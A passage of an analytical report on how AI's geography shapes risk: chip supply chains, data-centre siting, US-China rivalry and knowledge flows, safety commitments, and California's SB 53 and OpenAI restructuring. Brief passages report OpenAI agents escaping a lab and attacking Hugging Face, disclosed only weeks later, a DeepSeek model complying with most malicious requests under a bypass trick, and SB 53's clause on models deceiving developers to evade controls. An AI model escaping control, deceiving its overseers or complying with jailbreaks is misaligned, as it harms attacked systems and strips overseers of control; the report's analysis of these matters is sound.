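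Foreign factories also earn less. TSMC told investors in its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that these factories would lower its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and by 3 to 4 later. TSMC can afford this, since its gross margin was 67.7% that quarter. Time is a greater obstacle for anyone who wants to copy the Taiwanese cluster. Even with its experience, TSMC needs five to seven years to develop a new manufacturing technology, build the factories and reach high-volume production.

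### What labs gain from being near suppliers

San Francisco's labs are close to the chip designers but far from nearly everyone else in the supply chain. In 2016, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, personally delivered one of the company's first AI computers to OpenAI, though a courier could have delivered the same machine.

Being nearby is more likely to help before a chip exists. Designers must decide years ahead which calculations to speed up, and a lab's engineers know which ones slow their training. Neither side wants to publish its plans, so talking in person may help. OpenAI is designing a chip with Broadcom, headquartered in Palo Alto. Some suppliers evidently see a benefit too. According to UDN, the Japanese materials company Resonac has formed a group of 12 companies near Silicon Valley to develop chip packaging, with a trial production line.

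But Anthropic does similar work at a distance. It helps develop Amazon's Trainium chips with Annapurna Labs, an Amazon subsidiary whose engineers work largely in Texas and Israel. Long-distance collaboration may be slower, but Anthropic still uses Trainium on a very large scale.

Cloud computing needs less personal contact. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, and Amazon is a major supplier to Anthropic. Both providers are based in the Seattle area, nearly 700 miles from San Francisco. A contract sets the number of chips, the price and the delivery date, and the labs use the chips over a network. OpenAI and Anthropic have since opened offices there, which may help them work with their suppliers but also lets them hire Amazon's and Microsoft's engineers.

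None of these relationships has a known effect on safety practice. A lab that gets better chips sooner could use them for safety tests or for training a more capable model.

### Memphis and Abilene

Colossus 2, one of the world's largest AI data centres, is in Memphis, about 1,800 miles from SpaceXAI's headquarters in Palo Alto. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, is about 1,300 miles from San Francisco. A company called Crusoe built the site, and Oracle operates it and sells OpenAI the computing power. Plans for the site call for 1.2 gigawatts of electricity, equal to about 4% of the capacity of all the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025.

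Developers choose such places for land and for electricity they can get quickly. In 2024, xAI, a lab in Palo Alto, turned a disused factory in Memphis into the first Colossus in 122 days, partly by bringing in gas turbines. The following June, the civil rights group NAACP said it intended to sue over pollution from turbines running without permits beside people's homes.

Distance barely affects the researchers. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre, so a signal from San Francisco takes at least 21 milliseconds to reach Abilene, 2,100 kilometres away, and return, a delay that a person typing a command would not notice.

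The chips need to be much closer together. During training, they exchange results constantly, and each may have to wait for the others before it can continue. If a calculation required 1,000 exchanges in a row, the signals would take 21 seconds between San Francisco and Abilene, but 5 milliseconds between chips 500 metres apart. This is why companies put so many chips on one site. They have begun to link distant sites for a single training run, as Microsoft has done with data centres in Wisconsin and Georgia. This requires special networks and software that reduces the waiting.

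### Earthquakes

Two recent earthquakes in Taiwan each cost TSMC less than 1% of its revenue for the quarter. After a magnitude 7.4 earthquake on 3 April 2024, TSMC had more than 70% of its equipment working again within ten hours. It scrapped some wafers but expected to make up most of the lost production that quarter, and put its loss at about NT$3 billion ($92 million) after insurance. An earthquake of about magnitude 6 struck closer to its Tainan factories in January 2025, and TSMC estimated that loss at NT$5.3 billion ($161 million).

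These results are due to good engineering and some luck with location. The 2024 earthquake struck off Taiwan's east coast, while most of the factories are in the west. In 1999, a magnitude 7.6 earthquake in central Taiwan killed about 2,400 people and cut power to Hsinchu's chip factories for days.

An earthquake in San Francisco would mainly threaten the people who work on AI. The US Geological Survey estimated a 72% chance of at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or greater in the Bay Area between 2014 and 2043. If the risk is the same every year, that is about 4% a year (1 − 0.28^(1/30) ≈ 0.042), or 12% over three years. After such an earthquake, models hosted in Texas or Tennessee could keep running with fewer people to monitor them, unless staff in London or elsewhere took over.

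Moving computers to Memphis still leaves them at risk from earthquakes. The city is near the New Madrid fault zone, where the US Geological Survey has estimated a 25% to 40% chance of a magnitude 6 or greater earthquake within 50 years.

### A blockade of Taiwan

A Chinese blockade of Taiwan could stop chip exports for much longer than an earthquake could. In January 2024, Bloomberg Economics estimated that a blockade would reduce world output by 5% in its first year, and that a war would cost about $10 trillion, or 10% of world output. In 2022, the research firm Rhodium Group estimated that a blockade would put over $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, before counting many of the knock-on effects. Both blockade estimates depend on assumptions about how long it would last and how other countries would respond, and neither isolates the effect on AI.

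Existing data centres would keep running, so labs would mainly lose growth. The world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. If all new supply stopped for a year, the industry would end that year with about 30% of the capacity it had expected (1 ÷ 3.3 ≈ 0.30). That would slow AI development sharply, which might give safety researchers more time. But during a military crisis, governments could also press labs to skip tests and put their best models to military use.

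### How much new factories help

TSMC has committed $265 billion to Arizona. The dates below come from Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026), UDN, and *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026).

| TSMC site in Arizona | Status or planned date |
|---|---|
| First factory | Producing 4-nanometre chips and contributing to profits |
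| Second factory | Built; high-volume production from the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third factory | Equipment to arrive in September 2027 |
| Fourth factory | Preparing the site in July 2026 |
| Packaging of the kind AI chips need | 2028 or 2029 at the earliest |

The last row is the most important for AI. A region needs chips, packaging and memory to finish AI processors, and the scarcest of the three limits how many it can finish. If Arizona could make 100,000 chips a year and had plenty of memory but no suitable packaging, it could finish none of them without help from elsewhere. TSMC currently sends chips made in Arizona to Taiwan for packaging, so a blockade of Taiwan would stop them too.

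The United States has about 3% of the world's chip-packaging capacity, according to UDN. TSMC and Amkor, an American packaging company, have announced a ten-year agreement for TSMC to buy packaging and testing in Arizona, where Amkor is spending up to $7 billion on a plant. The Trump administration effectively cancelled a planned packaging research centre in Arizona that was to receive $1.1 billion. Subramanian Iyer, an engineer who helped to plan the centre, told the New York Times that the cancellation had left the country more dependent on TSMC. Some start-ups are designing AI processors that need only simpler packaging.

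TSMC is also expanding in Taiwan, where it has 13 factories and packaging plants in development, compared with five or six abroad. This makes it hard to believe a claim, reported by MForum.ru, that 12 plants in Arizona would roughly match Taiwan's capacity. The company is also considering a site in Texas and plans to make 3-nanometre chips in Japan from 2028, according to UDN's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026).

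Companies are on course to spend $200 billion on chip plants in the United States through 2030, enough to raise the country's production capacity by half. World Trade Scanner's *Taiwan Chip Risk*, which cites these figures from the industry association SEMI, says progress is slow because companies will not build American plants until customers promise to buy the chips, and customers are reluctant because the chips cost more. From about 2029, the new factories should soften the effect of a blockade of Taiwan, but most of the capacity AI depends on will still be there.

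### Restricting and monitoring computing power

The same concentration gives governments unusual power over AI. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large data centres are hard to hide, regulators can count chips, and the few suppliers can refuse to sell them. An algorithm is harder to control because it can be emailed across a border.

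Governments already use this power through export controls. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The rules also bind many foreign companies, because their factories rely on American tools and software. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell China an extreme ultraviolet machine, so SMIC has to make advanced chips with older machines, which takes more steps and wastes more wafers.

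Some evidence suggests that the controls constrain Chinese AI companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. But the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If each were as powerful as Nvidia's H100, the standard of comparison, 140,000 chips would equal about 2% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of that year. That would be enough for a very large training run if one buyer had them all, though smuggled chips probably go to many buyers.

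Governments could use the same leverage for safety, for instance by requiring cloud providers to report very large training runs or by asking chipmakers to build in a way to check a chip's location. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed location checks, mainly to catch smugglers. Inspectors might also have to visit a data centre to confirm that it holds the chips its owner declared. For this kind of oversight, access to sites in Memphis or Abilene would be more useful than an office in San Francisco.

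So far, however, governments have used export controls mostly to decide who gets chips, and have attached few conditions on how labs test their models. They also trade the controls for other things, such as money, and then can't use that leverage to demand safety tests. In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China if the American government received a quarter of the revenue.

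### A reason to build rival chains

A country has a strong reason to make its own chips if another government can cut off its supply. In 2024, China announced a third state investment fund for chips, worth 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine in Shenzhen. Export controls had kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China, but the team included former ASML engineers who knew how they worked. The prototype generated extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for that.

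Chinese chipmakers are also growing. SMIC's sales rose 20% in the second quarter of 2026. The memory maker CXMT increased its share of all working memory chips from 4% to 10% in a year, according to Counterpoint Research. Export controls don't fully explain this growth. China set up its first national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the main American restrictions. Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026) attributes CXMT's growth to domestic demand for ordinary memory, rapid expansion and a worldwide shortage. CXMT's share slipped to 9% in the third quarter and may fall further as South Korean companies start supplying a new generation of high-bandwidth memory, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026).

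China can restrict supplies too. Observer reports that China dominates the processing of rare earths, metals used in chipmaking equipment. It also reports that TSMC has begun looking for equipment that needs less of them. If each side replaces what it buys from the other, both will be safer from sudden restrictions, but each will also lose some of its ability to restrain the other or to see how much computing power the other has.

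The evidence that concentration makes countries build separate supply chains is therefore fairly good, even if export controls are only part of the cause. The evidence that it makes labs hurry is much weaker. A lab might rush to use its advantage before a rival catches up, or it might spend longer on testing. Amodei argued in January 2025 that strict export controls could preserve an American lead, and a lab with a lead would lose less by delaying a release. To find out how labs use a lead, researchers would need to compare how long labs test their models when they expect to stay ahead and when they expect a rival to catch up soon.

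## Competition and contact between American and Chinese hubs

Most of China's leading AI developers have their headquarters in four cities.

| City | Main AI developers |
|---|---|
| Beijing | ByteDance, Baidu, Moonshot AI, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), Xiaomi |
| Hangzhou | Alibaba, DeepSeek |
| Shanghai | MiniMax, StepFun, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Shenzhen | Tencent, Huawei |

Local universities partly explain where Chinese AI companies are located. Z.ai grew out of a research group at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, studied at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou. Hangzhou is about an hour from Shanghai by fast train, but Shenzhen is about 1,200 miles from Beijing. The largest companies have offices in several of these cities.

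### How concentrated each country is

In *AI Patents in the United States and China*, Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to recognise AI patents and applied it to patents granted up to 2023. For each country, they picked the ten places with the most AI patents in the first five years of the data. They calculated what share of each later year's AI patents came from outside those ten places.

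The share of China's AI patents produced outside its original ten cities doubled from about 13% to 26%. In the United States, the share from outside the original ten areas rose from 28% in 1981 to 48% in 2010 and then barely changed. These figures, from Fang and colleagues, show that Chinese AI patenting has been spreading faster, not that it is "more geographically diffuse", as they call it. The original ten Chinese cities still produced about three quarters of the country's AI patents, compared with about half for the original ten American areas.

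Even that comparison is shaky, because the list of ten American cities dates from around 1980 and the Chinese list from the late 2000s. An American city that became a major hub in the 1990s counts as outside the ten, however many patents it produces. The study also places each patent at its owner's address, which may be far from the inventors. The biggest patent holders include IBM in the United States and State Grid, an electricity company, in China, so the results are weak evidence about frontier labs. Judging by headquarters alone, China's frontier labs are more spread out than America's, since no Chinese city dominates as the Bay Area does.

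Chinese researchers also work together across long distances. *The network advantage* (Barabuffi, Cricchio and colleagues, 2026) studied 26 Chinese regions between 2006 and 2020. Papers with authors in more than one region rose from 21% to 28% of the country's AI papers. For each region, the economists averaged the AI patenting of all the others, giving more weight to those it published with most often. They estimate that if patenting per person doubled in a region's partners, the region's own would rise by about 3.7% (2^0.0521 ≈ 1.037).

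Strong regions may attract more co-authors. Barabuffi and colleagues tried to correct for this with data on elite universities founded before 1966, which affect who collaborates with whom. The correction assumes that these universities do not raise local patenting in other ways. This is doubtful, since their graduates also work for local firms. The study also treats neighbouring regions such as Shanghai and Zhejiang, Hangzhou's province, the same as distant ones, so some of the benefit may come from people who meet often.

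Almost all the gains went to regions where private companies did most of the high-tech research. Regions dominated by state-owned or foreign companies gained practically nothing from their partners. If safety knowledge works the same way, a distant lab will benefit from a published test only if it has staff able and willing to use it.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score. In May 2026, Epoch AI used it to estimate that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, for example, came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released the previous November, scored 153.5. That put Kimi at least five months behind, though the margins of error on the two scores overlap.

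Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but OpenAI and Google also publish open-weight models, and Alibaba keeps some of its models closed. Epoch AI compared the United States and China directly and found a longer lag. Further estimates in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* differ by date and skill.

| Comparison | Estimated lag |
|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American ones, since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
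| Open-weight behind closed, October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Open-weight behind closed, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open-weight behind closed at understanding furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Open-weight behind closed at hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The real lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot practise on, and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But people who run private tests on Chinese models often use other companies' servers to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured server can make a model look worse than it is. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, adds that Epoch AI's index relies on simple standard set-ups, while models learn to code with more elaborate software. The gap may already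 be small in practice. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that two Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

None of these estimates isolates the effect of location. Chinese labs also have much less computing power than American labs, partly because of export controls, and a San Francisco lab with the same shortage would probably fall behind too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

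Labs near the leaders can also lag. Meta is about 30 miles from Anthropic and has enormous computing power, but its Muse Spark, released in April 2026, scored 155.1, which Claude Opus 4.6 had passed two months earlier. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than the models OpenAI and Anthropic released that same month, but this is weak evidence that distance does not matter, because Google DeepMind has researchers in Mountain View as well as London.

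The index also dates models by their release. If an American lab finishes a model and spends three months testing it for dangers, its lead will look three months shorter than it is.

### How capability crosses the Pacific

Some knowledge travels through publications. Fang and colleagues measured how often Chinese patents cite American patents relative to Chinese ones, adjusting for the number of each. For example, if Chinese patents made 300 citations to 3 million American patents and 400 to 2 million Chinese ones, the rates would be 1 and 2 per 10,000, giving a ratio of 0.5. A ratio of 1 would mean no preference for either country.

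The ratio has risen in both directions since about 2005. Chinese AI patents draw on American patents more heavily than other Chinese patents do, while American AI patents draw on Chinese ones less heavily than other American patents do. The data stop in 2023, before Chinese open-weight models became popular in the United States, so the flow may be more balanced now.

Open weights let a company on another continent use a model without any contact with its developer. Among San Francisco companies, Airbnb runs its customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen, and the coding company Cursor has used a version of Kimi.

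Labs can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Outsiders cannot check these figures, but if they are right, distance delayed MiniMax's access to the new model by a day at most.

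Observers disagree about how much distillation helps. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, argues that distillation speeds up the costly last step from a strong model to a nearly frontier one. The firm also says Chinese labs have world-class researchers and strong models of their own.

Sometimes a rival only needs to learn that something is possible. Liang has said he decided to hire researchers for large language models after ChatGPT became popular, according to China Chatbot's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*. He could learn of ChatGPT's popularity as easily in Hangzhou as in San Francisco.

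Espionage depends on access to people or systems inside a company. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Ding had used his access as an employee to copy files about Google's AI chips and data centres to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. The verdict does not show how much the files helped anyone in China, and successful thefts may never become public.

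### Returning researchers and visas

Researchers who move between the countries also carry tacit knowledge. Wu Yonghui, who had spent about 17 years at Google, took over ByteDance's basic AI research in 2025. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI and became a chief scientist at Tencent the same year.

Most of the movement of researchers has been towards the United States. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among top researchers at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Most who move to the United States seem to stay. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another think tank, followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked in the United States in 2019, and 87 of them were still there in 2025.

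Chinese labs can also get close to the frontier with staff who have never worked abroad. Researchers at Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of DeepSeek's authors and found that more than half had only studied and worked in China, while about a quarter had some American experience. DeepSeek could still learn from American labs through their papers and products, but it evidently did not depend on hiring large numbers of their former staff.

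Visa policy affects which researchers move between hubs. In September 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee, initially for a year, on new H-1B visas, which employers use to hire skilled foreigners. The fee mainly affected people applying from abroad, so a lab could still hire a Chinese graduate of Stanford without paying it. A frontier lab could afford the fee for a researcher in Beijing, but a small safety non-profit in Berkeley might not be able to. If so, the fee would restrict safety recruitment more than capability recruitment.

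That October, China introduced a visa for young foreign scientists and engineers, who can apply without an employer. It does little for Chinese citizens abroad, who need no visa to return. Whether they go back probably depends more on pay, computing power and family.

China may also restrict travel in the other direction. In March 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek had asked some employees to hand in their passports. Such restrictions could protect trade secrets, but they would keep researchers from conferences where they might hear about new safety problems.

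Foreign researchers can still visit the Chinese labs. In May 2026, a group of American and British AI experts and writers spent nine days with DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba Cloud and others. According to China Chatbot, the labs' engineers were eager to exchange technical knowledge. The labs also wanted good publicity. One source told The Beijing News that Chinese engineers had more practical experience than their visitors. The account describes technical discussion but no changes to safety tests.

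### Whether safety practice crosses too

Chinese companies have signed promises similar to those of Western labs. Zhipu AI was among the companies that signed the Seoul summit's commitments in May 2024. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed another set through a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to maintain safety teams, test their models by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, protect data and be more open about risks. The Chinese commitments have no equivalent to the Seoul commitment to decide in advance what level of risk would make a company stop.

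In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a safety framework. It covers dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. For each danger, developers set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line, which a model must not cross unless safeguards make the risk acceptable. The laboratory then tested a range of Chinese and Western models. It found that none crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation.

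The lines closely resemble the thresholds in Western frameworks, which anyone in Shanghai could read online. If the idea did come from those frameworks, the lag was 22 months from Anthropic's first framework, compared with an average of seven months for capabilities. This is a rough comparison based on one document. Chinese labs also had less need for a voluntary framework, because since August 2023 they have had to register public chatbots with the government and assess their security. These checks focus heavily on political content and illegal material.

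A framework published in Shanghai does not bind DeepSeek in Hangzhou. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. The US government wants American models to win, so an independent replication would be more convincing. Anyone can also remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, however well its developer trained it.

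Safety specialists from the two countries continue to meet in person. In October 2026, a Concordia AI delegation visited OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and briefed its staff on how China approaches AI safety. The group also held meetings in New York and Washington and attended a private AI conference in Berkeley. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises Politico's account. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI said the Americans especially wanted to know whether China would slow down if the United States did, and how seriously Chinese companies took the risks.

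Concordia AI could have given the same briefing by video, but meeting in person may have made frank answers easier, particularly about a possible slowdown, which neither government had endorsed. OpenAI has not announced any change to its safety practice as a result. Concordia AI does not train frontier models, so it can explain what Chinese labs think but cannot make promises for them.

### The dialogue between governments

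Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported on 24 September that the two governments had just held their first AI dialogue, although American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden.

The following day, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, and China confirmed both a day later. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

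In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports the same aims and adds that Bessent expected progress in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi Jinping were about to meet.

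Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed no major military operation should start without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this, though China's state news agency reported that Xi had called for joint work to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). News coverage of the summit mentions no formal session of the new dialogue or exchange of safety tests. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December.

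The incident channel could be valuable if a group of agents escaped from a lab, as OpenAI's did, and started attacking computers in the other country. It would work only if the lab's government knew about the escape and chose to report it. In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy, suggests that China would handle a serious AI incident as it handled COVID-19, by withholding information. The American record is also mixed, since OpenAI took weeks to disclose its agents' escape.

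### Whether rivalry weakens caution

Many people fear that competition between the two countries makes labs and governments less careful. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models teams that can finish sooner by skimping on safety. More teams and greater hostility between them could raise the risk of disaster. Better information about one another's progress could also raise it, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners. The model assumes that the first team to finish wins a decisive prize, and it leaves out any safety knowledge the teams might share. If the model is right, it is much safer for visiting researchers to compare safety tests than to compare their latest results.

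Officials on both sides have used the rivalry as a reason not to slow down. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American labs to keep their lead (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China Daily, a state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal to pace the frontier a "self-serving bid for profit". Schaefer thinks China takes AI risks seriously but rejects the idea that its own progress is the problem. These statements show that rivalry makes a joint slowdown harder to agree on, but they are not evidence that a lab dropped a particular test because of a competitor abroad.

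Having several hubs also has advantages. Labs in different countries work under different laws and may look for different dangers. Chinese law requires some checks before a public launch, while American labs have developed more detailed tests for catastrophic misuse. An alternative supplier can help in an emergency too, as a Chinese model did after the attack on Hugging Face.

A careful hub cannot stop a careless one from releasing a dangerous model. Suppose each hub has a 10% chance of wrongly judging such a model safe to release, and that the hubs decide independently. The chance that at least one hub releases it is then 19% with two hubs (1 − 0.9²) and 34% with four. Sharing test results could lower these figures by helping each hub judge better, although hubs that rely on the same faulty test would all make the same mistake.

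Open-weight releases make such mistakes hard to reverse, because developers cannot recall downloaded copies. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3, Z.ai's open-weight model, could turn newly published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Each attack cost about $1,000. Open models lag closed ones in hacking by six to seven months, so software companies have about that long to prepare after a closed model gains a dangerous skill. They can use that time only if the lab with the closed model tells them what it found.

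## California as the labs' home state

Most of America's frontier labs have their headquarters in California, so a single state government can try to regulate them. Some of its rules apply to any company that does business in the state, wherever it is based. Others, such as its refusal to enforce non-competes, protect people who work there. State officials can also bargain with a local company over jobs, taxes and any approvals it needs. A lab could escape the workplace rules and much of the bargaining by moving to Texas, but the rules on doing business would still apply unless it gave up its Californian customers.

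### What SB 53 makes labs publish and report

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the state's main law on frontier AI, in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text. The law covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 calculations. About 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need roughly a month for that many, running at 40% of their top speed. Most of the duties apply only to large developers, whose revenue (including affiliated companies) exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must:

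- publish a safety framework and follow it
- summarise, with each new model, its tests for catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger

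A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The model would have to do so by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or by escaping control.

The legislators acknowledged in the preamble that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily. The attorney general can now sue a lab that breaks its own framework, but for at most $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for Google. A lab can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification. Although confidential, the summaries on internal use are a bigger change, because outsiders rarely get to test unreleased models.

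The threshold for reporting an incident is high. Most kinds count only if they kill or injure someone or cause harm on a catastrophic scale. Even without such harm, an incident counts if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, this materially raises catastrophic risk, and it happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty to report the Hugging Face attack. Its lawyers could dispute whether the agents had deceived the company and whether the risk had risen enough. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI filed one.

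### Protection for whistleblowers

SB 53 also protects employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of such incidents. A lab may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the act, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power over the problem. It also may not use a contract to prevent such reports. Large labs must provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the lab must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway.

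SB 53 protects employees who report to certain people, but outside evaluators are not among them. OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak this autumn, and he said the company's stated reason was how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator. SB 53 would probably not protect that communication. It might protect his warnings inside OpenAI about monitoring, if they went to the right managers and he had good reason to think the danger was grave enough.

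### Which duties depend on location

Morrison Foerster's legal comparison, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, notes that SB 53 does not expressly limit developers' duties to companies based in California. Microsoft, based in Redmond, Washington, can therefore have the same duties as OpenAI.

By contrast, SB 53 does not specify whether its whistleblower rules, which are part of California's Labor Code, cover people who work outside the state. California courts generally presume that a state law does not govern events elsewhere unless legislators made that intention clear. The rules therefore protect an Anthropic safety researcher in San Francisco, but probably not her colleague in London.

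New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, although neither is home to a major frontier lab. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the Illinois law.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reach | No territorial limit | Models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state | The same wording, for registration |
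| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

New York can regulate a model built entirely in San Francisco as soon as the lab offers it to New Yorkers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard, because labs release their models nationwide. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that New York's narrower wording could help against challenges under the Dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that stops states from unduly burdening interstate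 trade.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* may bring auditors into labs' California offices. The bill requires a lab to show its auditor unredacted versions of what it publishes, but allows the lab to insist that the auditor read them on its premises.

California gains little from being the labs' home state when it regulates publishing and reporting. But its rules may be easier to enforce, since a court can collect a penalty more easily from a company with offices and bank accounts in San Francisco than from one in Hangzhou.

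### The attorney general and OpenAI

OpenAI's 2025 restructuring is the clearest case of location giving a regulator leverage. OpenAI began as a non-profit and later set up a company under it to raise money. OpenAI then wanted to convert that company into one that could issue ordinary shares. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, including those incorporated elsewhere. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, but its staff and most of its operations were in San Francisco, so Bonta could have challenged the plan in court.

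He agreed not to object after OpenAI made a series of commitments. The agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI on 27 October includes these safety terms:

- The non-profit keeps control of the company and appoints its directors.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the non-profit and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
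- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings.
- The non-profit must tell the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority.
- Senior executives must be available to meet his office every quarter.

Several of these terms preserved existing powers. The committee had held its authority since September 2024, and the agreement describes its right to approve the company's safety decisions as consistent with earlier practice. Bonta mainly made those powers harder to remove, because the agreement can end only if both sides consent in writing.

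The committee's independence is less certain. The agreement requires only two of the non-profit's directors, including the chair, to stay off the company's board, and it gave OpenAI a year to arrange the second. KPBS (2025) reported that OpenAI did not respond when asked for details of how it would keep the non-profit independent.

OpenAI also promised to keep its headquarters in California. The promise is subject to the directors' legal duties, and the non-profit can approve a move after giving the attorney general 21 days' notice. These terms would make it difficult to use the promise to keep OpenAI in the state if it decided to leave.

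Delaware also obtained concessions, although OpenAI is only incorporated there. Its attorney general, Kathy Jennings, reviewed the plan for more than a year, according to the Delaware Department of Justice (2025). She and Bonta pressed OpenAI to drop an earlier version that would have ended the non-profit's oversight. Bonta's authority was more open to dispute. In a letter to him that May, OpenAI (2025) noted that a petition about the plan had raised questions about the extent of his powers and whether California or Delaware law applied.

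He had this leverage only because OpenAI was a charity. Anthropic, Google and Meta are also based in California, but they were never charities, so he could not have demanded the same terms from them.

### Whether a home state is too lenient

A state that depends on an industry may treat it leniently, because an official who asks a company to stay has something to lose if it leaves. The preamble to Bonta's agreement credits OpenAI with thousands of jobs and over $1 billion of economic benefit to California each year, and it anticipates more hiring and tax revenue.

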